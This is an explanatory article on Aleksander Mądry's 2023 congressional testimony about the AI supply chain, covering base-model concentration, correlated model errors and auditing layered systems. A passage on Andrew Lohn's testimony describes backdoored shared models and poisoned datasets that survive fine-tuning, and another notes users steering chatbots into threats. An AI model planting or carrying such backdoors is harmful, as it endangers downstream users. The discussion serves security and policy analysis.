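# Aleksander Mądry's 2023 House testimony on the AI supply chain

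## The March 2023 hearing and what Mądry said

On 8 March 2023 Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), testified about artificial intelligence before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. His central argument concerned what he called the AI supply chain, in which a few firms train very large and costly models, many other firms build on top of those models, and users of the finished product depend on the work of several organisations. He argued in his *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) that current AI is not well suited to this arrangement, and that policies that don't account for the chain's complexity "seem destined for failure".

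According to MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress*, a Politico newsletter about large technology companies' hold on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) mentioned Mądry's remark that very few players could compete at the top of the chain. Most of the members' questions that afternoon were about jobs, China, warfare or bias, while Mądry also talked about who supplies the AI and who depends on the supplier.

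### The hearing and the witness

The hearing, titled "Advances in AI: Are We Ready For a Tech Revolution?", was the first that the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation held in the new Congress. It took place a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, chaired the hearing, and Gerald Connolly of Virginia was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. According to the official transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Advances in AI* (2023), Mace read an opening statement about ethics, transparency and innovation, then told the room that ChatGPT had written every word of it.

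Three other witnesses testified. Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit he had founded to work on AI and other emerging technologies. He wanted above all to beat China. Scott Crowder, a vice president at IBM, spoke mainly about quantum computing. The House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023) hearing page lists Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organisation in Washington, as the minority's witness. She wanted legislation soon.

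Mądry was the academic on the panel. According to the biography that the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) filed with the hearing papers, he held a chair in computing at MIT, directed the Center for Deployable Machine Learning and co-led the university's AI Policy Forum. He had earned his doctorate at MIT in 2011 and worked at Microsoft Research and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne before joining the faculty. The earliest papers on his homepage are about algorithms for networks and graphs, while those from about 2018 onward focus heavily on how trained models fail. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) deals with inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model get them wrong, and *Noise or Signal* (2021) deals with the role of a picture's background when a model recognises the object in front of it. Mądry's years of research on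 what happens to models when conditions change are relevant to his testimony because a supply chain moves a model away from the conditions under which its builder tested it.

Governments funded at least part of his research at the time. On the *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2023), which he signed four days before the hearing, he listed about $4.9 million in related federal research grants over three years, most of it from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He also listed $775,000 from Singapore. He declared no directorship or advisory post at any organisation with an interest in the subject. The form covers only government money, so it doesn't show whether companies also funded his research.

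Later that year Mądry joined OpenAI, one of the few firms at the top of the chain he had described. By October 2023 he was leading its new Preparedness team. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes the team's job as forecasting and guarding against catastrophic risks from the company's most capable models. OpenAI moved him to a research project in July 2024, according to Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* (2024); Fortune (2025) describes the role as related to AI reasoning. He resigned in May 2026, and in October La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported that he was returning to work with the OpenAI scientist Jakub Pachocki.

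### The words he used

The AI supply chain is the network of models, datasets and tools, from different organisations, that together produce an AI product. The term does not refer to using AI to run warehouses or shipping. A base model, which many researchers call a "foundation model", is a large general-purpose model on which other systems are built. Upstream means nearer to the base models and large datasets, and downstream means nearer to the finished product and its user. A composite system is a product made of several AI components, often from different suppliers.

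Mądry's running example was a company that wants to use AI in hiring. It would probably combine a few hiring models from outside vendors rather than build its own system from scratch. Those vendors might have used tools from other companies, and all of them might rely on a base model such as OpenAI's GPT. The diagram in his statement shows the general pattern. A base model is at the top, followed by models for narrower tasks, such as summarising text, transcribing speech and extracting key facts. Below those are the products, which are a hiring tool, a podcast app and a personal assistant. The supply chain is more of a web, because one component comes from a different base model.

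The written statement distinguishes GPT, the base model, from ChatGPT, the chatbot that runs on it. Mądry was less precise when he spoke, and gave ChatGPT itself as an example of an upstream tool. The slip is harmless, but the distinction matters to the argument because one company can both serve the public directly and supply the base model for other companies' products. When Kweisi Mfume, a Democrat from Maryland, asked him to explain the supply chain, Mądry began by saying that there was "no longer just one entity who gathers the data, trains the model" and puts it to work.

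Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already used the phrase before Congress in May 2022, when he testified at another House hearing about risks to "the artificial intelligence supply chain". Lohn meant the datasets, models and programming tools that AI developers share freely with one another. He compared developers to bakers, few of whom grow their own grain or raise their own hens, because most people who build an AI system take ready-made parts and adjust them, sometimes with a few lines of code.

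Lohn's concern was security. An attacker could corrupt a shared dataset while labelling it, or publish a trained model with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that the attacker can trigger later with a chosen signal. He said there was no good way to tell whether a downloaded model contained a backdoor, and that one could survive even after a developer adapted the model to a new task. He asked Congress to support trusted versions of the shared resources, to pay for audits and basic upkeep, and to encourage agencies to collect a list of the components in the software they buy or build.

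The two accounts describe how developers work in similar ways, and Lohn's point about backdoors already concerns flaws that travel downstream. In Lohn's account, the chain fails when somebody tampers with it, but Mądry thought it could fail without an attacker, even if every firm in it did its job properly. Mądry's claim is stronger and harder to legislate for. Lohn also described a culture of sharing in which developers could quickly download thousands of powerful models, whereas Mądry described a market with very few suppliers at the top.

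### Four points on paper, three aloud

Mądry makes four points in his written statement. AI systems, especially those that people can instruct in ordinary language, will become deeply integrated into the economy and society. They bring both opportunities and risks, which society has to balance deliberately. Treating AI as human can mislead the people who regulate it. The AI supply chain creates problems of reliability and regulation, and will shape who holds power in a world that runs on AI.

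Mądry had five minutes to speak, so he combined the first two points of his written statement and kept the other two. He ended with the supply chain, warning that lawmakers would have "a major blindspot" if they focused only on the other points. His spoken argument was milder than the written one and left out most of the technical case. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, he said that composite systems would be harder to predict, audit and regulate, but he did not give the written statement's three reasons for this or repeat its sentence about policies destined for failure.

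Mfume seems to have worked from the written testimony, since he asked about the "fourth" of the overarching points. He asked the only question about the supply chain that afternoon. Mądry answered with the hiring example and spoke of a few critical models that much of the economy would depend on. Mfume then moved on to China.

### Plain language and fast adoption

Mądry's first general point was about why he expected the chain to grow so quickly. He gave two reasons for the sudden success of tools like ChatGPT, one of which was scale. He wrote that such a system works on a simple principle, which is to take a passage and produce a word that is likely to come next. For example, after "Once upon a time, in a land far far" the model suggests "away". Earlier systems had used the same principle for years, but the new ones had hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training)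 and used at least 160 times as much text as the whole of Wikipedia.

The other reason was the interface. Users could ask ChatGPT to draft a memo about a hiring meeting, or to write to a vendor complaining about a suitcase, in the words they would use with an assistant. "No AI expertise required," Mądry told the subcommittee. He expected this to bring AI into writing, design, programming, medicine and teaching, and he welcomed the prospect. He imagined a patient personal tutor for every student and tools that would suggest scientists' next experiments.

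The supply chain results from these two reasons together. Their scale makes base models too expensive for almost anyone to build, but because they work with plain language, almost anyone can use them, including small companies with a product to sell.

### The risks he listed

Mądry grouped the general risks under three headings. The one closest to his own research was brittleness, which means that an AI system's performance can drop rapidly on data unlike its training data. Researchers had long studied this problem in older systems, and he argued that it persisted in the new ones. When asked which weighs more, a pound of feathers or two pounds of gold, ChatGPT replied that they weigh the same, probably because the question closely resembles a riddle that appears many times in its training text. The same over-reliance on training data could produce "hallucinations", confident and wholly inaccurate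 answers to unfamiliar questions. Brittleness also makes it easier for people to make a model misbehave deliberately, and users had already gotten chatbots to produce threats and declarations of love by wording their prompts carefully.

Mądry next discussed bias. Developers often train language models on text from Reddit, a discussion site with plenty of offensive material, and a model can repeat or amplify the prejudices in that text. It can also pass on biases that its designers do not know they hold. Under misuse, he listed fraud, faked intimate images and mass disinformation, all of which had already happened. He thought technical fixes could help with misuse, but that it was ultimately a policy question.

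He judged these risks real but manageable, since researchers had already identified and studied many of them. That is slightly at odds with his remark, about a page earlier, that even experts had "a very poor understanding of the extent of these issues". Researchers can know that a kind of failure exists without knowing how often it will occur in a given product, and a company that buys a hiring tool needs to know how often it will occur.

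Mądry did not include extinction on his list. When Mace asked whether AI could endanger humanity's existence or whether that was just science fiction, he answered that a "Terminator-style scenario" did not worry him much. He was more afraid of a mundane, corrosive harm like that of social media, with companies tuning the new models for profit and maximum adoption. Later in the hearing, he said he was "really worried" about preparations for war fought at machine speed, a danger Schmidt had raised. By December, Mądry had become OpenAI's head of Preparedness and his emphasis had changed. His statement to a Senate forum on AI that month focused specifically on catastrophic risk.

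### The warning against treating AI as human

Mądry argued that because a chatbot writes like a person, its users either believe it outright or assume they understand the reasoning behind its answer. He had asked ChatGPT how many countries have names that start with V. It replied that there were none, overlooking Vietnam and Venezuela, and when he asked it to confirm, it said it was sure. He also worried that people who relied on such tools every day, especially children, would lose some of their ability to reason.

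Mądry's most useful example for policy is the duty to explain. Some laws require whoever makes a decision about a person to justify it to that person. When a human makes the decision, the natural way to comply is to ask them for their reasons in plain words. Mądry called it misguided to do the same with an AI system that has a chat interface. Even experts do not know exactly why such a model generates what it does, so nobody, including the person affected, can tell whether its fluent answer describes the process behind the decision or is just more plausible text.

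Mądry supported the warning with a broader claim, that these tools are "simply pattern extractors". This is more contentious than his example requires, since a system could reason perfectly well and still give a false account of how it reached a decision. He acknowledged in a footnote that AI researchers disagree substantially about whether to call what ChatGPT does reasoning. He did not address the objection that people often misreport their motives too, and the law accepts their explanations anyway. He made the narrower point that lawmakers wrote the duty with human decision-makers in mind and cannot assume that it will serve the same purpose when the answer comes from a machine.

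Mądry wanted "a robust technical and legal framework" for decisions that AI systems make, instead of a simple request for reasons. He did not outline one, but called it an active area of research and cited legal scholarship, including work by Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban on a right to contest AI decisions, which would let a person challenge the outcome itself.

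## Why many products depend on a few base models

A company that has to defend an AI system's decision about a job applicant has often built very little of that system. In Mądry's hiring example, the vendor of the employer's tool needs to transcribe recorded interviews, summarise them and pick out the key facts, and it can buy a model for each task from another firm. Each of those firms only has to adapt a base model to one task, because the base model can already handle ordinary language.

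The diagram in Mądry's statement describes upstream models as needing a great deal of computing power and data, and downstream ones as having a low barrier to entry. A speech-to-text model is as useful to the podcast app in the diagram as to the hiring tool, so products that seem unrelated can share a component in the middle of the chain as well as the base model at the top. Cen (2025) points out in *AI Supply Chains* that products can also depend on the same datasets.

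### Expensive to train, cheap to build on

Mądry attributed the reliance on a few base models to cost. No official figures existed, but he cited estimates that developing and running ChatGPT cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and he expected the next generation to cost much more. Eric Schmidt told the same hearing that a very large language model cost $100 million or $200 million to build. Neither an employer nor its vendors would ever spend that much on screening applicants. Once OpenAI has spent the money, a vendor can build on the model for far less and get abilities that it could not have produced itself.

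Mądry concluded that there would be very few base models and an "almost Cambrian explosion" of startups and new uses downstream. The costs easily explain the explosion but less easily explain the shortage of suppliers, because many large corporations and governments could find a few hundred million dollars if they wanted to. Mądry added that building base models needs highly specialised skills, but he didn't explain why those skills would stay in a handful of firms.

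Mądry's evidence from early 2023 was mostly about companies building on base models. More than 900 companies and other organisations were already using OpenAI's, in fields that included education, manufacturing, finance, retail, healthcare and government. In a single week that February, Coca-Cola, Spotify and Snap announced plans to use AI built on OpenAI's systems, including an AI disc jockey at Spotify and a chatbot at Snap. These examples showed how quickly companies would build on another company's model, but they all involved the same supplier, so they couldn't show how many suppliers the market would support. Schmidt came closer to answering that when, according to the House transcript, he told Gerald Connolly that four or five American or British companies had extremely large language models and that China had at least one, at Baidu.

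### What can go wrong when products share a model

In his written statement, Mądry imagined a base model whose flaws made a hiring tool unfairly disfavour applicants from one high school, perhaps because of an error in collecting the data or a bias that its creators had never examined. A graduate turned down by one prejudiced employer can normally apply to another. But if the next employer's tool has the same flaw, it will probably reject them for the same reason, and they may struggle to find any job. Each employer would reject only a few people from that school, so none would notice much. The example assumes that the flaw survives when vendors adapt the model, and Mądry said only that downstream systems would "likely" inherit it.

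Mądry asked what would happen downstream if an upstream model suddenly went offline. The hiring tool, the podcast app and the personal assistant could all stop working at the same time, even though their makers have no dealings with one another.

Sharing a language model could create risks for banks even if the model works properly. If many financial institutions use the same model to help manage assets, they may draw similar conclusions from the same news and all sell the same assets at once, pushing prices down further. Each bank's decision could look sensible by itself. In *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, Gambacorta and Shreeti, two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, describe the same risk and argue that shared data and models can make a period of financial stress worse. Like Mądry, they warn of a possibility and don't report a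 case in which it has happened.

Mądry argued that even a base model that worked perfectly would give its supplier power over where, when and how people use AI. He thought this would matter for society, geopolitics and national security. Kweisi Mfume picked up this point when he asked how the supply chain would "structure the distribution of power". Mądry's answer dealt only with the economy's dependence on a few models, not with what their suppliers could do with their position.

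Mądry was blunter with other members. According to the House transcript, he told Connolly that the government "cannot abdicate AI to the big tech", because the government's priorities differ from the companies'. He told Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, that the companies there were doing a great job but that the country should not leave a strategically important technology to them alone.

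### Second thoughts at MIT

In his testimony, Mądry treated it as likely that only a few firms would supply base models. He was more cautious less than two months later in *Who will provide AI to the world?* (Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues, 2023), which he and four colleagues published on 1 May as the third post in a series on their blog, Thoughts on AI Policy. They thought it was too early to tell whether many firms would compete to supply base models or a few would dominate.

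The concern goes beyond the cost of training. In most industries, expansion eventually brings diminishing returns. A toy factory that keeps hiring, for example, gains less from each new worker once the floor gets crowded and the workers need more management. AI models had so far kept improving as they got bigger, and nobody knew when that would end. A newcomer would therefore have to risk a fortune on an uncertain outcome, which is easier for a rich company that already leads.

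Users might also help a leading developer stay ahead. If a model learns from its users, a popular model improves faster and attracts more users, who improve it further. Hopkins and colleagues doubted that this was happening yet, since the developers of popular models released updates only every few weeks. They also worried about lock-in. A vendor that adapts its hiring tool to the quirks of one base model may find it expensive to move the tool to a rival's model. However, former employees of OpenAI and Google had already founded Cohere, Anthropic and Adept, so the leaders could not easily keep their expertise to themselves.

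The fourth post, *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI* (Cen, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023), came out that June without Mądry's name on it. It describes what a dominant supplier could do to the firms that build on its model. The supplier could raise prices until it had taken most of their profits, favour certain customers, or launch its own hiring tool and drive out the vendors that buy its model. It could also unintentionally make their products unreliable, because suppliers often change base models without documenting the changes. Sometimes they withdraw a model altogether, as OpenAI had done with Codex, which wrote computer code. A vendor with no other supplier to switch to has to repair its product every time this happens.

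Competition among the vendors would still be worth having. If one monopolist sold the base model and another sold the hiring tool, each would add its own markup, and the employer would pay even more than if a single monopolist made both.

### Mapping the dependencies

In November 2026, Cen, Gailmard and four colleagues published *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, an attempt to record who depends on whom. Mądry had thanked Cen for her help with his testimony, so the paper is not an outside test of his idea, but the researchers have released their data for anyone to check.

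The researchers started with 36 large providers of base models. They searched Google for each provider's partnerships, investments and other deals, month by month from November 2022. A language model then read the pages and listed every pair of related organisations, the kind of relationship, and who supplied whom. After much cleaning of the data, they built a network of 4,520 organisations with about 37,500 ties from more than 13,000 documents. They checked 50 relationships by hand and found that 45 matched the source in every respect and one was partly wrong. They could not check the other four, in some cases because the page no longer existed.

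Some of the ties between companies form chains like the one Mądry described. ByteDance, which created TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud service, so it depends on both companies. IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one.

To measure concentration, the researchers looked only at ties between companies. One of their measures comes from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard tool in competition economics. They squared each company's share of the ties, added the squares, and divided 1 by the total. The result is the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration. It would be ten if ten companies each had a tenth of the ties, and one if a single company had them all.

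| Part of the network | Companies | Ties held by the top 10% of companies | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

The figures for models fit Mądry's prediction. More than 1,200 companies have ties, but the ties are as concentrated as if 28 companies had equal shares. Some of that fit was inevitable because Cen and colleagues searched for documents about 36 providers, which were therefore bound to have many ties. The differences among the providers are more informative, since each was covered by the same set of searches. Google had 1,345 connections and OpenAI had 981, while Cohere had 220 and xAI had 206.

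Each tie also counts equally, whether it is a small trial announced in a press release or a contract on which a company's whole business depends. Companies that attract journalists will look more central than they are. The researchers think revenue figures would probably show more concentration. Other dependencies never reach the public record. Earlier in the project, Cen said that confidentiality clauses were hiding many things from the team.

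The researchers also conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. After falling in 2023, the share of ties held by the top tenth of companies has risen, and so has overall inequality between companies. But the equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which by the study's own definition means less concentration. All three measures can rise together if many small firms join at the bottom while the group at the top also grows. That would be less worrying than a market narrowing to two or three suppliers.

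Among companies with ties that involve AI models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the most links to firms outside their own cluster of partners and customers. The researchers infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies. That is reasonable given their position, but the study doesn't measure how much would stop working if one of them failed or how quickly customers could find a replacement.

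The map also includes layers above the top of Mądry's diagram. When the researchers ranked organisations by how far upstream they supply, the chipmaker TSMC came first, followed by other chip and computing firms. Some of these layers have even fewer suppliers than the market for models. According to Gambacorta and Shreeti, Nvidia controls more than 90% of the market for specialised AI chips, and three companies have nearly three-quarters of the cloud market. They found base models "more contestable", with over 300 on offer, though only a handful of firms dominated. The narrowest part of the chain is probably a step or two above where Mądry placed it, at the base model.

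### Falling prices and open models

At the 2023 hearing, Schmidt told Eric Burlison of Missouri that training a model is very expensive, but anyone can put the trained model on a laptop and use it. He was warning about terrorists, but the point also applies to a hiring vendor, which can bypass the big suppliers by using an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that other people can run and modify it.

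Many more developers have entered the market since then. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reports in its brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* that the number of firms developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and they tended to hold that position for only a few months. A monopolist would have had little reason to cut prices this much. The OECD nevertheless calls the market "highly oligopolistic" because it costs so much to enter. It also warns that lower prices may not reduce users' bills, since AI agents process far more text for each task.

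Mądry's expectation of very few competitors holds up better for closed models, which customers can reach only on the supplier's terms, than for the market as a whole. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage on Microsoft's cloud service and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. The number of organisations creating models nearly doubled during 2025, from 43 to 85, but most of the newcomers made open models, and the number making closed models stayed fairly stable. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in the year.

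Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability, but they processed less than 30% of the text. Demirer and colleagues suggest that closed models have advantages the usual tests miss. The difficulty of switching may also be part of the explanation. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about a quarter to a half between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave over 90% of their usage to a single model, which suggests they were only trying out the others. A firm that uses two models may also buy both from the same supplier. OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so its customers probably switch more readily than an ordinary hiring vendor would.

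Competition of this kind gives the vendor some protection against a supplier that raises its prices, but less against flaws that products share. If most vendors switch from last year's leading model to this year's, they still have a model in common, and a job applicant from a high school that the model is biased against may still face the same prejudice at every employer. Open models protect better against outages, because more than 20 companies host some of them and a vendor can run its own copy. But a popular open model can pass on its flaws just as a closed one can.

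Open models also weaken a supplier's control, at least for customers who don't need the most capable systems. But the OECD warns that suppliers could offer their best models only to selected customers, which would favour companies that are already large. Countries with little AI industry would be exposed to foreign suppliers' prices and service disruptions, and to other governments' export controls.

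## Why AI systems built in layers are hard to predict and audit

Mądry argued that current AI is poorly suited to supply chains, unlike conventional software, which works well in many layers. A payroll program, for example, may run on a database, which runs on an operating system, and its programmer rarely has to think about either. A hiring vendor may have many AI suppliers to choose from, but it still has to find out how their models will behave once it connects them.

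He gave three reasons for the difference. AI systems may change each other's behaviour when connected, hidden overlaps in their data may make them fail together, and none of them has guaranteed performance. He spent about a sentence on each, with no example or citation, so the case for these reasons rests mostly on later research.

### Components that change each other

A vendor can fine-tune a base model by training it further on the vendor's own data, such as past interviews. This produces a single new model, in which nobody can separate what came from the base model from what came from the interviews. A vendor can also chain models together by feeding one model's output to the next. Chaining leaves the models unchanged but can give them unfamiliar input. A summariser that did well on clean text may do badly on transcripts in which a speech-to-text model has garbled the speech of applicants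 with some accents, and the hiring tool may then mark those applicants down. Mądry listed this brittleness among the general risks, but here the unfamiliar data comes from another company's model.

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A classifier from an outside supplier labels all this a crisis, and the system files a formal report about a moment of stress. The problem comes from combining the components, each of which does roughly what its maker intended.

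### Models that make the same mistakes

Overlaps in training data matter most when a company relies on one model to catch another's errors. Suppose a vendor uses one model to look for errors in its interview summaries and a second to check the first, and each misses 10% of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the first model misses 100. If the second model's misses are unrelated to the first's, it catches 90 of those, and 10 errors (1%) go undetected. But if both models learned from the same data and miss the same kinds of errors, the second may catch none of the 100, and up to 10% of all errors go undetected.

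Most real cases will probably fall in between. If each model misses a share p of errors and the correlation between their misses is r, both models miss a share p² + r × p(1 − p) of them. With p at 10% and r at 0.5, 55 of the 1,000 errors get past both models, while a vendor that assumed independence would expect 10.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer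 to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A vendor that buys the two best models may therefore get models that are less independent than it expects. Some of the agreement could be harmless, because good models will agree when they are right and a question's official answer is wrong. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that question difficulty explained little of the trend.

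The evidence on why this happens is weaker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It lists overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback, and similar architectures as possible causes. Mądry was right that models fail together, but none of these studies shows how much of the problem comes from shared data.

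Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a language model chosen at random from a varied set, around 20% got none. Shared error doesn't explain all of the difference, since some applicants are a poor match and competent recruiters would also reject them.

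### Components without guarantees

Guarantees about each component let a vendor calculate how the whole system will perform. Suppose one supplier could guarantee that at most 2% of its transcripts contain a serious error, and another could guarantee that at most 3% of its summaries of sound transcripts do. A vendor combining the two models would then know that at least 95% of its summaries were sound, without knowing how either model works.

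AI suppliers usually offer test scores rather than guarantees of performance. A score is an average over one set of inputs, and it may not hold for the inputs a model receives from another company's model. The lack of a guarantee is probably the most important of Mądry's reasons, because if suppliers could guarantee performance on any input, the vendor wouldn't need to understand how the components interact.

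### The supply chain as a graph

Mądry returned to these problems in *AI Supply Chains* (2025), which he wrote with Aspen Hopkins, Cen and three others. They represent a supply chain as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a model or a dataset, and an arrow runs from a component to whatever a company makes from it. A component's ancestors are all the models and datasets it was made from, directly or indirectly. The researchers define four problems in terms of the graph.

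One paper compares non-modular AI components to ingredients in a blended soup. It formally defines a system as non-modular if a different set of components could have produced exactly the same behaviour, so that nobody can work back from the finished system to its parts. This explains why a failure is hard to trace, but Mądry made a slightly different point to Congress, that components change when someone connects them. The definition also fails to distinguish AI from ordinary software, because a program that adds 1 and then 2 behaves exactly like one that adds 2 and then 1.

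Hidden interactions are links between models or datasets too far up the supply chain for a developer to see. A vendor might fine-tune a base model on a dataset without knowing that the dataset came from the same source as the base model's training data. The finished model could then be overconfident about whatever appears in both, and the vendor would have no reason to check for this.

Control is dispersed when a supplier can make a change that the vendor cannot undo by adjusting its own component. The vendor then has to accept the change or find another supplier. This is probably becoming more common, since Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026) found that organisations increasingly rely on AI components and services outside their direct control.

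A cycle is a path of arrows that leads back to where it began. If companies use a language model to write articles, and its developer later trains a new version on those articles, the model learns from its own output and everyone's writing may become more alike. Training on enough text from other sources could weaken this effect. Cen and colleagues point out in their map of the industry that a cycle has no clear upstream or downstream end, so an auditor has no obvious place to start.

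### Explanations that get worse along the chain

The 2025 paper's first case study concerns a hiring tool whose vendor has to explain the tool's decisions. An explanation is an estimate of how much each detail about an applicant affects their score. LIME, a common method, makes many small changes to the applicant's details, records how the score changes, and fits a straight-line approximation to the results.

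A company with access to the whole system could do this directly. In the case study, each supplier instead explains only its own model and passes the explanation on, and the vendor combines them using the chain rule from calculus. Each explanation comes from a limited number of trials, so each brings some error with it. For a straight chain of d models, the researchers proved that the expected squared error in the final explanation is at most:

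C^(d−1) × E + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2))

E is the error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream. C and K depend on how sharply the models respond to small changes and how noisy the explanations are, among other things. If C is 2, a chain of five models can multiply the original error by 16 and add 15K. The researchers showed that the bound is tight, so the error can grow this fast, but if C is below 1, the original error shrinks along the chain.

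The researchers also simulated chains in which each model drew on several others, which drew on several more. The models were small neural networks with three hidden layers, trained on artificial data with 12 features. In each of 50 trials, they compared the two kinds of explanation for 100 made-up cases. The explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain became longer or each model drew on more suppliers. Typical errors grew too, although the smallest errors seemed to shrink slightly. A rejected applicant who followed the supply-chain explanation would have to change more about their application to get a different result.

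The researchers acknowledge that their training conditions may not have been realistic. They argue that this doesn't matter because they were studying how well explanations transfer and could have used untrained networks.

A bigger weakness is the assumption that the vendor has to rely on its suppliers' explanations. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, so the vendor could explain a decision itself by running altered versions of the application through the whole product. The researchers mention this option but don't pursue it because it can take hundreds or thousands of queries to the upstream models. Prices have fallen so far that a vendor could probably afford this for a disputed rejection, if not for every applicant.

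### Fairness choices that carry downstream

The other case study asks what happens when the developer of a base model makes it fair in one sense and a vendor then fine-tunes it with a different aim. The researchers treat the base model as a fixed set of features, and fine-tuning as choosing new weights for them. Their theorem puts limits on the overall size of those weights:

(v / b) × A ≤ size of the weights ≤ t × B

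The base model's output depends to some degree on a sensitive trait, such as sex, and fine-tuning can change that degree. The vendor that fine-tunes the model also wants to limit how much the output depends on another trait. Undoing the upstream developer's work makes the output depend more on the first trait and requires larger weights, but a strict limit on the second trait requires smaller weights. The vendor can therefore reverse the upstream choice, but it may have to give up some accuracy or some of its own fairness target.

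To test this, the researchers trained more than 10,000 image models on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The models had to identify the type of bird, and the background stood in for a sensitive trait. The researchers used three definitions of fairness: equal rates of positive predictions for both backgrounds, equal rates of false positives, and, the strictest, equal rates of both true and false positives. They varied how strongly they enforced fairness in the base model and again during fine-tuning.

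Enforcing fairness more strongly upstream made the fine-tuned models less accurate at a given level of fairness. The definition of fairness used upstream affected the available trade-offs more than the one used downstream, and using the same definition at both stages had no consistent advantage. An auditor who has found a base model fair therefore can't assume that products built on it will be fair too. The result also complicates Mądry's example of a hiring tool biased against one high school, because it suggests that fine-tuning can change a property of the base model as well as pass it on.

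The experiment probably made the upstream choice seem more influential than it often is. The researchers fine-tuned only the last layer of each model, so the imaginary vendor had less freedom than a company that retrains a whole model. The models were also very small by current standards, with roughly 11 million parameters, and both stages involved the same task.

Neither case study used a large language model or a commercial product. Many companies now adapt a model with written instructions, without changing its weights, and the fairness theorem doesn't cover that. Both studies also fix the graph in advance, whereas an AI agent, which uses outside tools to carry out a task in many steps, may choose some of its components as it works. The paper gives good reason to expect these problems in layered systems but can't show how serious they are in the products people use.

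### Testing the parts or the whole

Ordinary software is less tidy than Mądry's contrast suggests. Programmers build on packages of other people's code, and those packages depend on others that the programmers may never have heard of. Software licences also routinely disclaim any guarantee. In 2025 a self-replicating attack called Shai-Hulud spread through hundreds of packages.

Mądry's distinction holds only as a difference of degree, because AI products contain ordinary software and so have these dependencies too. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, lists chips, cloud services, datasets and pre-trained models among the things that AI supply chains add. An engineer can usually list the packages in an ordinary program, read the code and replace a faulty part. But a list of the models in a hiring tool wouldn't show that two of them had learned from the same text, and nobody can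 read a model's parameters the way a programmer reads code.

A stronger objection is that an auditor may not need to understand the chain. An employer could send the finished hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the name of the high school, and compare the scores. Different scores would reveal a bias against one school, whether it came from the base model, the vendor's data or the way the components interact.

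Neumann and Singh accept that testing the whole application arguably avoids the problem of the chain, but they object that it doesn't explain the result. A tester might discover that the mental health chatbot reports too many employees, but the company would still have to work out whether to change the classifier, the database search or the rule that connects them. Neumann and Singh reviewed existing audits of language models and found that most examine a model or component by itself, or a finished application as a black box. They want auditors to follow data through the points where components meet and to test different configurations.

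Neumann and Singh argue for such audits but don't try one, so their paper doesn't show how many extra faults the audits would find or what they would cost. They are also inconsistent about how widespread the problem is. At one point they write that all supply chains have non-modular interactions, but elsewhere they allow that some are more like a salad, with ingredients that an auditor can pick out and inspect. The second view is easier to defend, and it would let auditors concentrate on the components that do blend.

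Tests of the finished product can also be unreliable when a language model grades the answers. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. They recommend checking each judge against answers known to be correct. The vendor of a hiring tool could use human-graded examples for this, but they take time to prepare, and the vendor would need to repeat the test whenever a supplier changed its model.

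Agents make it harder to say what the finished product is. An agent may find and choose a suitable service in the middle of a task, so two users of the same product can end up relying on different suppliers. Testers can try many likely combinations, but Neumann and Singh point out that agents working together also influence one another's later choices, which a test of any single path will miss.

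## Who is responsible when a layered system causes harm

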